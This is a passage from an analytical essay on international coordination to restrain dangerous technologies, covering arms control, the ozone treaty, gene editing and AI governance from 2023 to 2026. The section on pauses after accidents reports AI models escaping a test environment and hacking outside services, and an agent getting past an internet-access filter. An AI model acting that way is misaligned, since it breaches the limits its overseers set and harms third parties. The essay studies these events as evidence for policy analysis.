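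The inspectors could count only what governments declared or what somebody else found. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine again. In 2018, Russian agents poisoned a former spy in England with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

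Inspection worked much better against large stockpiles than against small secret ones. This matters for AI because a data centre with 100,000 chips is easier to find than a copy of a finished model, which can fit on a few disks.

### Ozone and climate

In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments later agreed to eliminate them. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) calls this a "start and strengthen" approach.

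Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world phased out more than 99% of its production and use of ozone-depleting substances, according to Eos' *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol*. The ozone layer is recovering.

A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could also sell the replacements. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which removed the advantage of staying out. Rich countries helped poorer ones with the cost of complying. Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring gases in the air. In 2018, they noticed that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions there soon fell again.

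The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 used some of the same ideas for greenhouse gases. It set binding limits for industrialised countries, meant to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels on average over 2008–2012, but set none for China or India. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against joining any treaty of this kind, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada withdrew in 2011. Most of the countries that kept their targets met them, some by buying credits from others, but worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

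Nearly every government then joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each sets its own target. Global greenhouse gas emissions reached a record in 2024, and *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes that the American withdrawal from the agreement took effect on 27 January 2026.

Carbon dioxide is easy enough to measure, so poor verification doesn't explain the difference. In 1997, nothing could replace coal, oil and gas at a similar price, and every part of the economy used them. The review *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* describes a distinction between "benign" problems, where countries want much the same thing, and "malign" ones, where their interests conflict. Some researchers consider ozone a benign problem for Europe. Success on a benign problem is weak evidence that governments could manage a malign one.

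The same government can also treat the two kinds of problem differently. Governments amended the Montreal Protocol in 2016 to limit hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Rabe (2026) describes how Congress passed a bipartisan law to reduce them, President Trump signed it in 2020, and the Senate approved the amendment by a large majority in 2022. Manufacturers had reasons to support the limits because they had newer chemicals to sell by then.

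### Edited babies

Heritable gene editing is different because restraint began with scientists. At an international meeting in 2015, the organisers declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Many countries also had laws against it. China had guidelines forbidding it but no clear criminal penalty.

He Jiankui ignored this consensus and created gene-edited twins, who were born in 2018. Several foreign scientists knew about his plans and didn't report them. Other scientists condemned him, and China imprisoned him and later made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos. The GW Regulatory Studies Center treats the case as proof that an ethical consensus has little effect without enforcement.

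That conclusion is too strong. Although thousands of laboratories have the basic tools, no other scientist is known to have followed him since. The norm has restrained nearly everyone who cared about a scientific career. It may now be harder to maintain, because in 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

One breach also did limited damage. He Jiankui created three gene-edited children, and creating more would require someone else to repeat the experiment, whereas a dangerous AI system could be copied in minutes.

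### What separated success from failure

These cases suggest five features that make restraint easier: rivals can check on each other, a substitute exists, few actors matter, the technology has little military value, and people have seen the harm. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Technology | Easy to check? | Substitute? | Who had to agree | Military value | Visible harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
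| Nuclear weapons (spread) | Mostly | Allies' protection, for some | Dozens of states | Very high | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | No | Other weapons | Most states | Doubtful | Little | Ban, with a huge secret breach |
| Chemical weapons | Stockpiles, yes | Other weapons | Most states | Limited | First World War | Declared stocks destroyed, some later use |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | A few large producers at first | Very low | Ozone loss | Over 99% phased out |
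| Greenhouse gases (Kyoto) | Yes | Few in 1997 | All large economies | Indirect | Gradual | Emissions rose |
| Edited babies | Not before birth | Embryo testing, for most parents | Many laboratories | None | Little | One known breach |
| Frontier AI | Partly | For some uses | A few companies and states | Very high | Limited so far | Undecided |

Six past cases are too few to show how much each of the five features matters, especially since several go together. A technology with great military value, for example, tends to have poor substitutes. But no single feature determined whether restraint worked. Governments could easily measure emissions under Kyoto and still failed to reduce them, and the NPT has done fairly well despite the enormous military value of nuclear weapons.

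Limits on frontier AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons but easier than limits on biological weapons, because data centres are easier to monitor than copies of finished models. Governments would also have to let inspectors in. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that China can't accept outside access to confidential models and training methods.

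No other technology does everything AI does, so banning AI would be like banning fossil fuels in 1997, when they had no full substitute either. But governments that wanted only to prevent superintelligence could still let companies sell systems that diagnose diseases or write software under supervision. Those systems would provide many of the benefits, much as other refrigerants replaced CFCs. However, they would not satisfy a government that wanted superintelligence in order to dominate its rivals.

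The most favourable condition for restraining AI is that few companies and countries can build frontier systems, but this helps only if the leaders take part. In 2007, governments frustrated by the UN's need for consensus began their own negotiations to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that can kill civilians years later. They set a deadline, allowed votes and included campaign groups. Wan and colleagues count 111 countries that signed the resulting treaty and recommend the same method for autonomous weapons. But the United States, Russia and China didn't sign, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war. An AI treaty without the United States and China could stigmatise dangerous projects, but it would leave out most of the companies able to carry them out.

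The biggest obstacle to restraining AI is its military value, since governments want it for intelligence, cyberattacks, logistics and weapons. Unlike nerve gas, it also has great commercial value. Chesterman observed in January 2026 that AI had produced no evidence of harm comparable to Hiroshima. Six weeks later, an American missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing 168 people according to Iranian authorities. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that blamed outdated information in Maven, an AI targeting system. Such cases may persuade people to restrict AI in targeting, but a system working from old data isn't evidence that an AI could escape human control.

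The five features leave out domestic politics. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, studied why governments sign arms control agreements and then fail to ratify them. No feature of the agreements, including the number of verification measures, reliably predicted missing ratifications. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly fewer of them, so strict inspection doesn't seem to deter governments from ratifying. The researchers suspect that domestic politics matters more. American treaties, for example, need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999. The researchers also point out that AI companies, unlike armies, might move to countries with weaker rules.

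Even a good score on all these features might not be enough, because past successes tolerated some failures. People call the NPT a success even though nine states have nuclear weapons, and the ozone layer could recover despite illegal factories in China. Restraint that mostly worked would not be enough for AI if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could end human control.

### Dasdan's comparison

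Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, scores AI much more harshly. He concludes that it is worse than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on all eight dimensions he compares. The working paper is preliminary and has not been peer reviewed, and he wrote it with help from AI systems.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
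| Separating civilian from military use | Partly possible | Possible through enrichment levels | Impossible |
| Verification | Visible facilities | Visible materials | Invisible software |
| Reputation | Strong taboo | Stigma | Prestige |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time to respond | Decades | Decades | Years |
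| Military and economic pressure combined | No | No | Yes |

Several of these ratings are hard to defend. Dasdan considers germ weapons verifiable because they need physical facilities, but the Soviet Union hid an entire germ weapons industry. He treats AI as invisible software and ignores the data centres that train it. He calls barriers to entry low but puts the cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. He also counts some disadvantages more than once. AI's mix of civilian and military uses makes it score badly on strategic value, on separating the two uses, and on combined pressure. His points about prestige and time are better. Governments admire leading AI companies, whereas few would take pride in a nerve gas factory. Countries signed a ban on possessing poison gas in 1993, 68 years after the ban on using it.

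Dasdan combines a separate set of five ratings into a "Tragedy Index". They cover the number of actors, the harm each does to the others, how strongly competition rewards racing, how much everyone loses if all race, and the difficulty of enforcement. Each rating is worth 10 if low, 100 if medium, 1,000 if high and 10,000 if extreme, and the index is their geometric mean:

index = (I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅)^(1/5)

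AI gets two high ratings and three extreme ones, for a score of 3,981. The nuclear rivalry between states and climate change each score 1,000. By these figures, AI is only about four times as hard to coordinate, though Dasdan concludes that it is orders of magnitude harder. The ratio also depends on his scale, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary. If the four levels were worth 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, AI would score only 1.5 times as high as nuclear rivalry.

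The ratings matter just as much. Dasdan rates the number of actors low for nuclear weapons and high for AI. He could have rated it low for AI too, because few companies can build frontier systems, and rated enforcement high instead of extreme, because inspectors can monitor data centres. AI would then score 1,000, the same as nuclear rivalry.

Dasdan also cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This is good evidence that countries at war quickly adopt a useful weapon. But it is little help in predicting whether governments could agree to limit AI before a war, because the two sides had no agreement limiting drones, and rivals at peace have more to gain from an agreement.

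### Technologies that people left alone

Lists of famous treaties can also understate how often people show restraint, because technologies that are quietly abandoned leave few traces. Suppose governments and companies have considered 100 dangerous technologies, developed 70 and dropped 30. If historians know about all 70 but only five of the 30, they will put the rate of restraint at 5 in 75, or 7%, when the true rate is 30%.

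The research group AI Impacts has looked for missing cases as part of its work on "resisted technological temptations", which it defines as technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to develop or use but approached with restraint. It has examined nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight) and vaccine trials in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose.

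Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, gives a longer list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). It includes human cloning, heritable gene editing and much medical research. American regulators, for example, blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. Grace points out that countries have largely refrained from human cloning and heritable gene editing without a worldwide treaty, even though a country might gain from them. Vinge's claim that banning a valuable technology merely ensures that someone else gets it first is therefore too general.

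In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often governments and scientists have held back from technologies, including weapons, and that this makes restraint on AI look less realistic than it is. Sweden, for example, worked towards a nuclear bomb for years before giving up in the 1960s, a decision that a count of nuclear-armed countries would miss.

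But the absence of a technology doesn't always show that people resisted building it. In 1964 the United States cancelled Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would have spread radiation as it flew. Officials worried that the missile was provocative, but ballistic missiles could also reach the same targets faster. Russia later developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile and announced a long test flight in October 2025. Restraint that lasts only until somebody finds a technology useful just delays it, although a 60-year delay would be very valuable for AI.

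Some of Grace's examples also involve excessive caution about technologies that could save lives. These examples show that societies can hold technologies back, but not that societies choose the right ones. The public can easily imagine the harm from a vaccine trial or a nuclear accident. AI is already useful to hundreds of millions of people, which may make it harder to restrict than a product nobody has tried.

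Secrecy creates the opposite bias. For nearly 20 years, the Soviet Union appeared from outside to be holding back from germ weapons while it ran a secret programme to develop them, and other breaches may still be unknown. Nobody has a complete list of the successes or the failures, so the historical record can't give a reliable probability that restraint on AI will succeed. It does rule out the strongest version of the coordination claim, that humans cannot hold back from a technology that would give them an advantage.

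### Rules made after a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think that governments are unlikely to agree on serious limits for AI until a disaster forces them to. They argue that a crisis can weaken opponents of regulation and make the harm of doing nothing obvious.

Their examples include the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. Within five months, governments had agreed on treaties to warn each other of accidents and help each other afterwards. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international standards for banks and to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which locked computers around the world for ransom, led governments to strengthen their cybersecurity agencies.

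The response was fastest where experts and institutions already existed. The IAEA was almost 30 years old when Chernobyl exploded, and central bankers had been negotiating common rules for decades. But governments can sometimes create institutions quickly. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the Morris worm, a program that a student released in 1988, disabled about a tenth of the early internet within a day. The US Defense Department's research agency then set up the first computer emergency response team.

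These crises mostly produced rules about safety and information. Most governments didn't abandon nuclear power after Chernobyl or break up large banks after the 2008 financial crisis. An AI accident might similarly lead to better reporting and testing, without stopping anyone from building more capable systems.

The COVID-19 pandemic shows that even a crisis that kills millions of people may not produce strong rules. Governments began negotiating a pandemic treaty in 2021. Manheim, who followed the negotiations, found in *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* that governments couldn't agree on what had gone wrong or what to do next time, so the treaty contains mostly generic commitments. He still takes from treaties like this one the optimistic lesson that countries can start negotiating over AI before they have worked out the details, though the pandemic treaty also shows that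 they might finish without agreeing on those details.

Wilkinson and colleagues include the pandemic as a cautionary tale, but most of their cases are crises that led to new rules. A fair test would start with all comparable crises and count how many led to agreement. Some crises have made competition worse. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, frightened American politicians spent more on missiles and space. If an AI disaster looked like an enemy attack, or revealed how powerful a rival's system was, governments might race harder.

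Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare for a crisis with treaty drafts, direct lines of communication between rivals, and procedures for shutting down dangerous models. Such plans would help most after an accident that people could contain and whose cause they could identify, but they might be unable to do either after the first serious loss of control over a very capable AI.

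## Attempts to restrain AI, 2023 to 2026

By the end of 2026, AI had caused a few small crises, and governments and companies had spent almost four years trying to restrain it. Their attempts differed in who they covered, whether they were binding and whether outsiders could check compliance. The most important difference is whether a developer held back because its rivals had agreed to do the same or for its own reasons.

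### Letters and summits

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the same month. No laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

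OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't start for some time. But that was OpenAI's own schedule, and Google announced a month later that it was training Gemini.

The letter is weaker evidence of a coordination failure than it seems, because many developers didn't think the next model would be dangerous. A developer who sees little danger will race even if it trusts its rivals. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but they didn't accept that the risk was a reason to stop their current work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people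 signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

Governments have mostly dealt with AI at summits. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise it for ignoring them.

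About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Britain, by contrast, objected that the text had too little on national security and how governments would manage AI, so a refusal to sign doesn't always mean that a country wants less restraint. In New Delhi a year later, the United States and China joined more than 80 other countries in endorsing a declaration with no concrete commitments.

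Chatham House observes that most international efforts on AI stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. Its researchers doubt that better-designed summits would change this, because rivals can't trust each other to keep to limits on military uses. The record of the summits fits that view, since countries could broadly agree as long as the text required almost nothing of them.

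### A company's promise to itself

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which went further than any summit. The policy sorted AI systems by level of danger and specified the precautions each level required. Anthropic pledged that if its precautions fell behind its models' abilities, it would pause until the precautions caught up. The pledge covered only Anthropic, which was free to change it.

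Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would instead publish reports on the risks of its models and plans for improving safety. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone.

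Anthropic's decision to weaken its own commitment is some of the best evidence for the coordination claim. Its founders had left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, yet they gave competition as a reason for the change. Their reasoning matches the assurance game, in which a developer that expects its rivals to race gains nothing by holding back alone.

But the new rule would work badly if every company adopted it. If two companies were equally advanced and both thought their next model was dangerous, neither would have to pause, because neither would have a significant lead. The rule would permit racing when the race was closest, which is when Armstrong and colleagues expect companies to take the greatest risks. A promise to pause if specified rivals also paused would avoid this problem, but it would require some way of checking on them.

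### Pauses after accidents

A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work, but because of their own accidents.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and four services that OpenAI didn't name. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest run on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

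OpenAI also introduced stricter monitoring. Automated systems look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to get round safeguards while models use tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run a model. A competitor that didn't monitor its models so closely would avoid that extra computing.

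Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It also said it would pause all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.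 Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions count against the idea that competition always forces companies to carry on. OpenAI gave up weeks of work on its most valuable products while its rivals were free to continue. But the companies also had selfish reasons to stop, since an AI company whose agents hack other businesses can expect lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, whether or not its competitors are careful. OpenAI and Anthropic paused at about the same time because their accidents happened close together. Neither had made its pause depend on the other's, so this wasn't collective restraint.

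The pauses were also short compared with the pace of AI. If capability doubles every four months, a two-week pause in all progress would delay it by only about a ninth of a doubling, and OpenAI stopped only part of its training.

OpenAI's first two-week pause ended, and the company also lifted the longer hold on its largest run. The September pause has a condition for ending instead of a date, and OpenAI itself decides when it has met that condition. OpenAI did not permanently stop developing the Astra models, since a later report on its research mentions GPT-6.2 Astra. The report does not show when OpenAI trained that model or what safeguards were in place, and outsiders could not tell from the name alone whether OpenAI had kept its commitment.

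### Asking rivals to slow down too

OpenAI and Anthropic did take some steps towards restraint that would also apply to their rivals. Both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter about the speed of AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then having the industry coordinate its pace, and finally getting governments to cooperate worldwide.

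Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman agreed that developers needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right".

Altman's promise is the clearest case in this period of one leading developer accepting a constraint because a rival had accepted it first. It limited secrecy rather than the speed of development. Evaluators inside a company can't stop it from training a dangerous model unless it gives them that power. But they could make a later agreement easier, because developers are more likely to hold back if someone they trust can confirm that their rivals are too.

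Anthropic let METR investigate it but had METR redact some of the evidence before publication. A company can therefore open itself to outside investigators and still keep information from its rivals. A competitor deciding whether to slow down would probably want to see the evidence that Anthropic would least like to share.

Other developers were less willing. Three days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried in November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Wang found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path", but VOA quotes no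 commitment by Meta to slow down.

Even companies that wanted to slow down together would risk violating American competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. The government could reduce that risk by setting the limits itself or giving companies legal permission to agree on them.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". Five days after the signing, he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

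Trump had said the weekend before that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he told the leaders at November's Asia-Pacific summit that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed watching. VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The accord might therefore give outside auditors a larger role, but Trump, who sponsored it, had ruled out using it to slow anyone down.

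### Laws with penalties

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose AI models, test them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can order its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. The strictest duties apply to the most powerful models.

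The EU law mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission has little control over a model that an American company trains and uses only internally. OpenAI's July accident happened during a test rather than in a product. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

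Regulators have little money. Chatham House puts the EU's budget for implementing and enforcing its AI law at €1 billion, and cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion worldwide in 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable, since regulators don't need to build as many data centres as the companies do. But regulators do need enough computing power and skilled staff to test a frontier model themselves. Otherwise, they have to rely on what the company tells them.

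In the United States, binding rules have come mainly from the states. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million for each violation, which is very little for companies that earn tens of billions of dollars a year. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

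New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, and developers had to begin registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Illinois has also passed AI legislation.

The federal government has moved away from restraining AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI rules from a larger bill, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

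The European and Californian laws show that governments can bind AI companies even while those companies are racing. A law can also bind several rivals at once, which a company's own policy can't. But none of these laws limits how capable an AI system may become, or requires a company to slow down because the whole field is moving too fast.

### The United States and China

European law applies to Chinese developers only when they put models on the European market, so it can't control what they build at home. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, held their first formal dialogue on AI under Trump in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each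 other and to hold further talks in November.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two countries' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports the White House's claim that both leaders had accepted the American term. Trump's officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI, so a promise to discuss its risks doesn't commit them to discussing machines that far exceed human ability.

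Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he wanted the next exchange to compare the two countries' methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would go further than warning each other after an accident. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri similarly argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

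Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The principle Bessent described is similar but covers a wider range of operations.

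VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the meeting. China's foreign ministry said both countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Nobody explained whether a commander would have to approve each attack or could approve a whole operation at once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government said how anyone would monitor compliance. Even two honest governments might interpret such a promise so differently that each thought the other had broken it.

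The next exchange on AI was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No public account of it seems to have appeared by early December, so the governments may have postponed it or held it quietly. The exchange had produced no announced limits on AI by then.

Meanwhile they kept competing. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent was leading talks on shared risks, some of which the race itself creates, but he argued that American companies had to stay ahead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

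Export controls restrain AI and carry penalties, but one country imposes them on another. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) says the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models. It also describes two weaknesses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. Chinese companies were also turning to domestic chips. Alibaba was training its next model on chips it made itself, and DeepSeek was reportedly using Huawei's. If Chinese companies succeed in switching, the United States will lose much of its ability to slow them, and any future agreement will have to track two separate supplies of chips.

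China has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack or were trained on sensitive data. Both governments are therefore willing to restrict dangerous AI when they can present the restriction as protection from foreigners.

The AI dialogue also depends on relations that could quickly get worse. It is part of the trade talks and could end if they collapsed. The current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen, a consultant at Washington's Asia Group, told the newspaper that agriculture was much easier to agree on than AI or chips. Progress on easier subjects might build trust for harder ones.

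### What the public wants

Polls suggest that American voters would accept slower AI development. In July 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stronger regulation, found that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development and 8% speeding it up. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% put speed first. In a poll published by the Future of Life Institute that October, 64% thought developers should never build superhuman AI or should wait until it was proved safe and controllable, while 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

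Two of these sponsors campaign for restrictions, but Gallup's survey gave a similar result. A more serious limitation is that the questions didn't cover the choice that worries governments most, which is whether to slow down if China doesn't. Someone can want AI development to slow everywhere and still want their own country to win if it doesn't. Supporting caution in a poll also requires no sacrifice, and politicians may safely ignore an opinion that doesn't change how people vote.

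Some politicians have taken up the demand. After Wang published his essay in November, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027.

### Explaining the deadlock

| Attempt | Who it covered | Binding? | Could outsiders check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | All laboratories, by request | No | The letter asked for this | No pause |
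| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies | No | Only what companies published | Each company set its own thresholds |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Anthropic | Only until Anthropic changed it | Partly | Dropped in 2026 |
| Pauses after accidents, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | No | Barely | Some work resumed within weeks |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Yes, if companies give access | Matching pledges |
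| White House accord, 2026 | Six American companies | No | Through auditors | No required slowdown |
| EU powers, since August 2026 | Developers selling in the EU | Yes | Yes | No general limit on capability |
| California's law, since January 2026 | Large developers | Yes | Partly | Required safety plans and incident reports |
| US-China talks, 2026 | Two governments | No | No | Plans for a warning channel |
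| American chip controls | Chinese buyers | Yes, imposed from outside | Partly | Some slowing, smuggling and more Chinese chips |

None of these attempts requires both American and Chinese developers to slow down. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman offered an explanation in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, before the EU had finished its AI law. He argued that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. He gave three reasons: companies have taken over much of the research and power that governments used to have, most governments fear driving innovation elsewhere, and international institutions are bad at solving shared problems. He repeated the point about power and interest in *Silicon Sovereigns*.

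Much of what happened in 2026 supports Chesterman. OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause, what to stop and when to resume. The American government, which has more power over them than any other government has, asked for voluntary promises. Chesterman had also written that the United States acts decisively only when it sees AI as an arms race that one side must lose. Its chip controls fit that description well, since it imposed binding rules on China's chip supply within weeks but none on how fast its own companies could develop AI.

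Chesterman's account explains the companies' calls for restraint less well. Amodei and Altman both have a lot of power over AI, and both asked for a slower pace. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Chesterman suspected that large companies ask for regulation partly because it raises their competitors' costs. That could explain some of their support, but OpenAI also shelved one of its models when no rule required it to. The companies seem to have some interest in restraint as long as it doesn't make them fall behind.

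His second reason also looks too strong in California's case. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered there, and neither left when the state regulated them. A law limiting how powerful their models could be would give them a much better reason to move, so California's experience shows only that modest rules needn't drive developers away.

Chatham House agrees with much of this but puts more weight on the rivalry between the United States and China. It argues that the United States sees no reason to accept international limits when it could regulate its own industry, while other countries fear losing access to American or Chinese technology if they push for strict rules. The UN usually needs consensus, which tends to leave only commitments that no country objects to. The New Delhi declaration seems to have had the same problem outside the UN.

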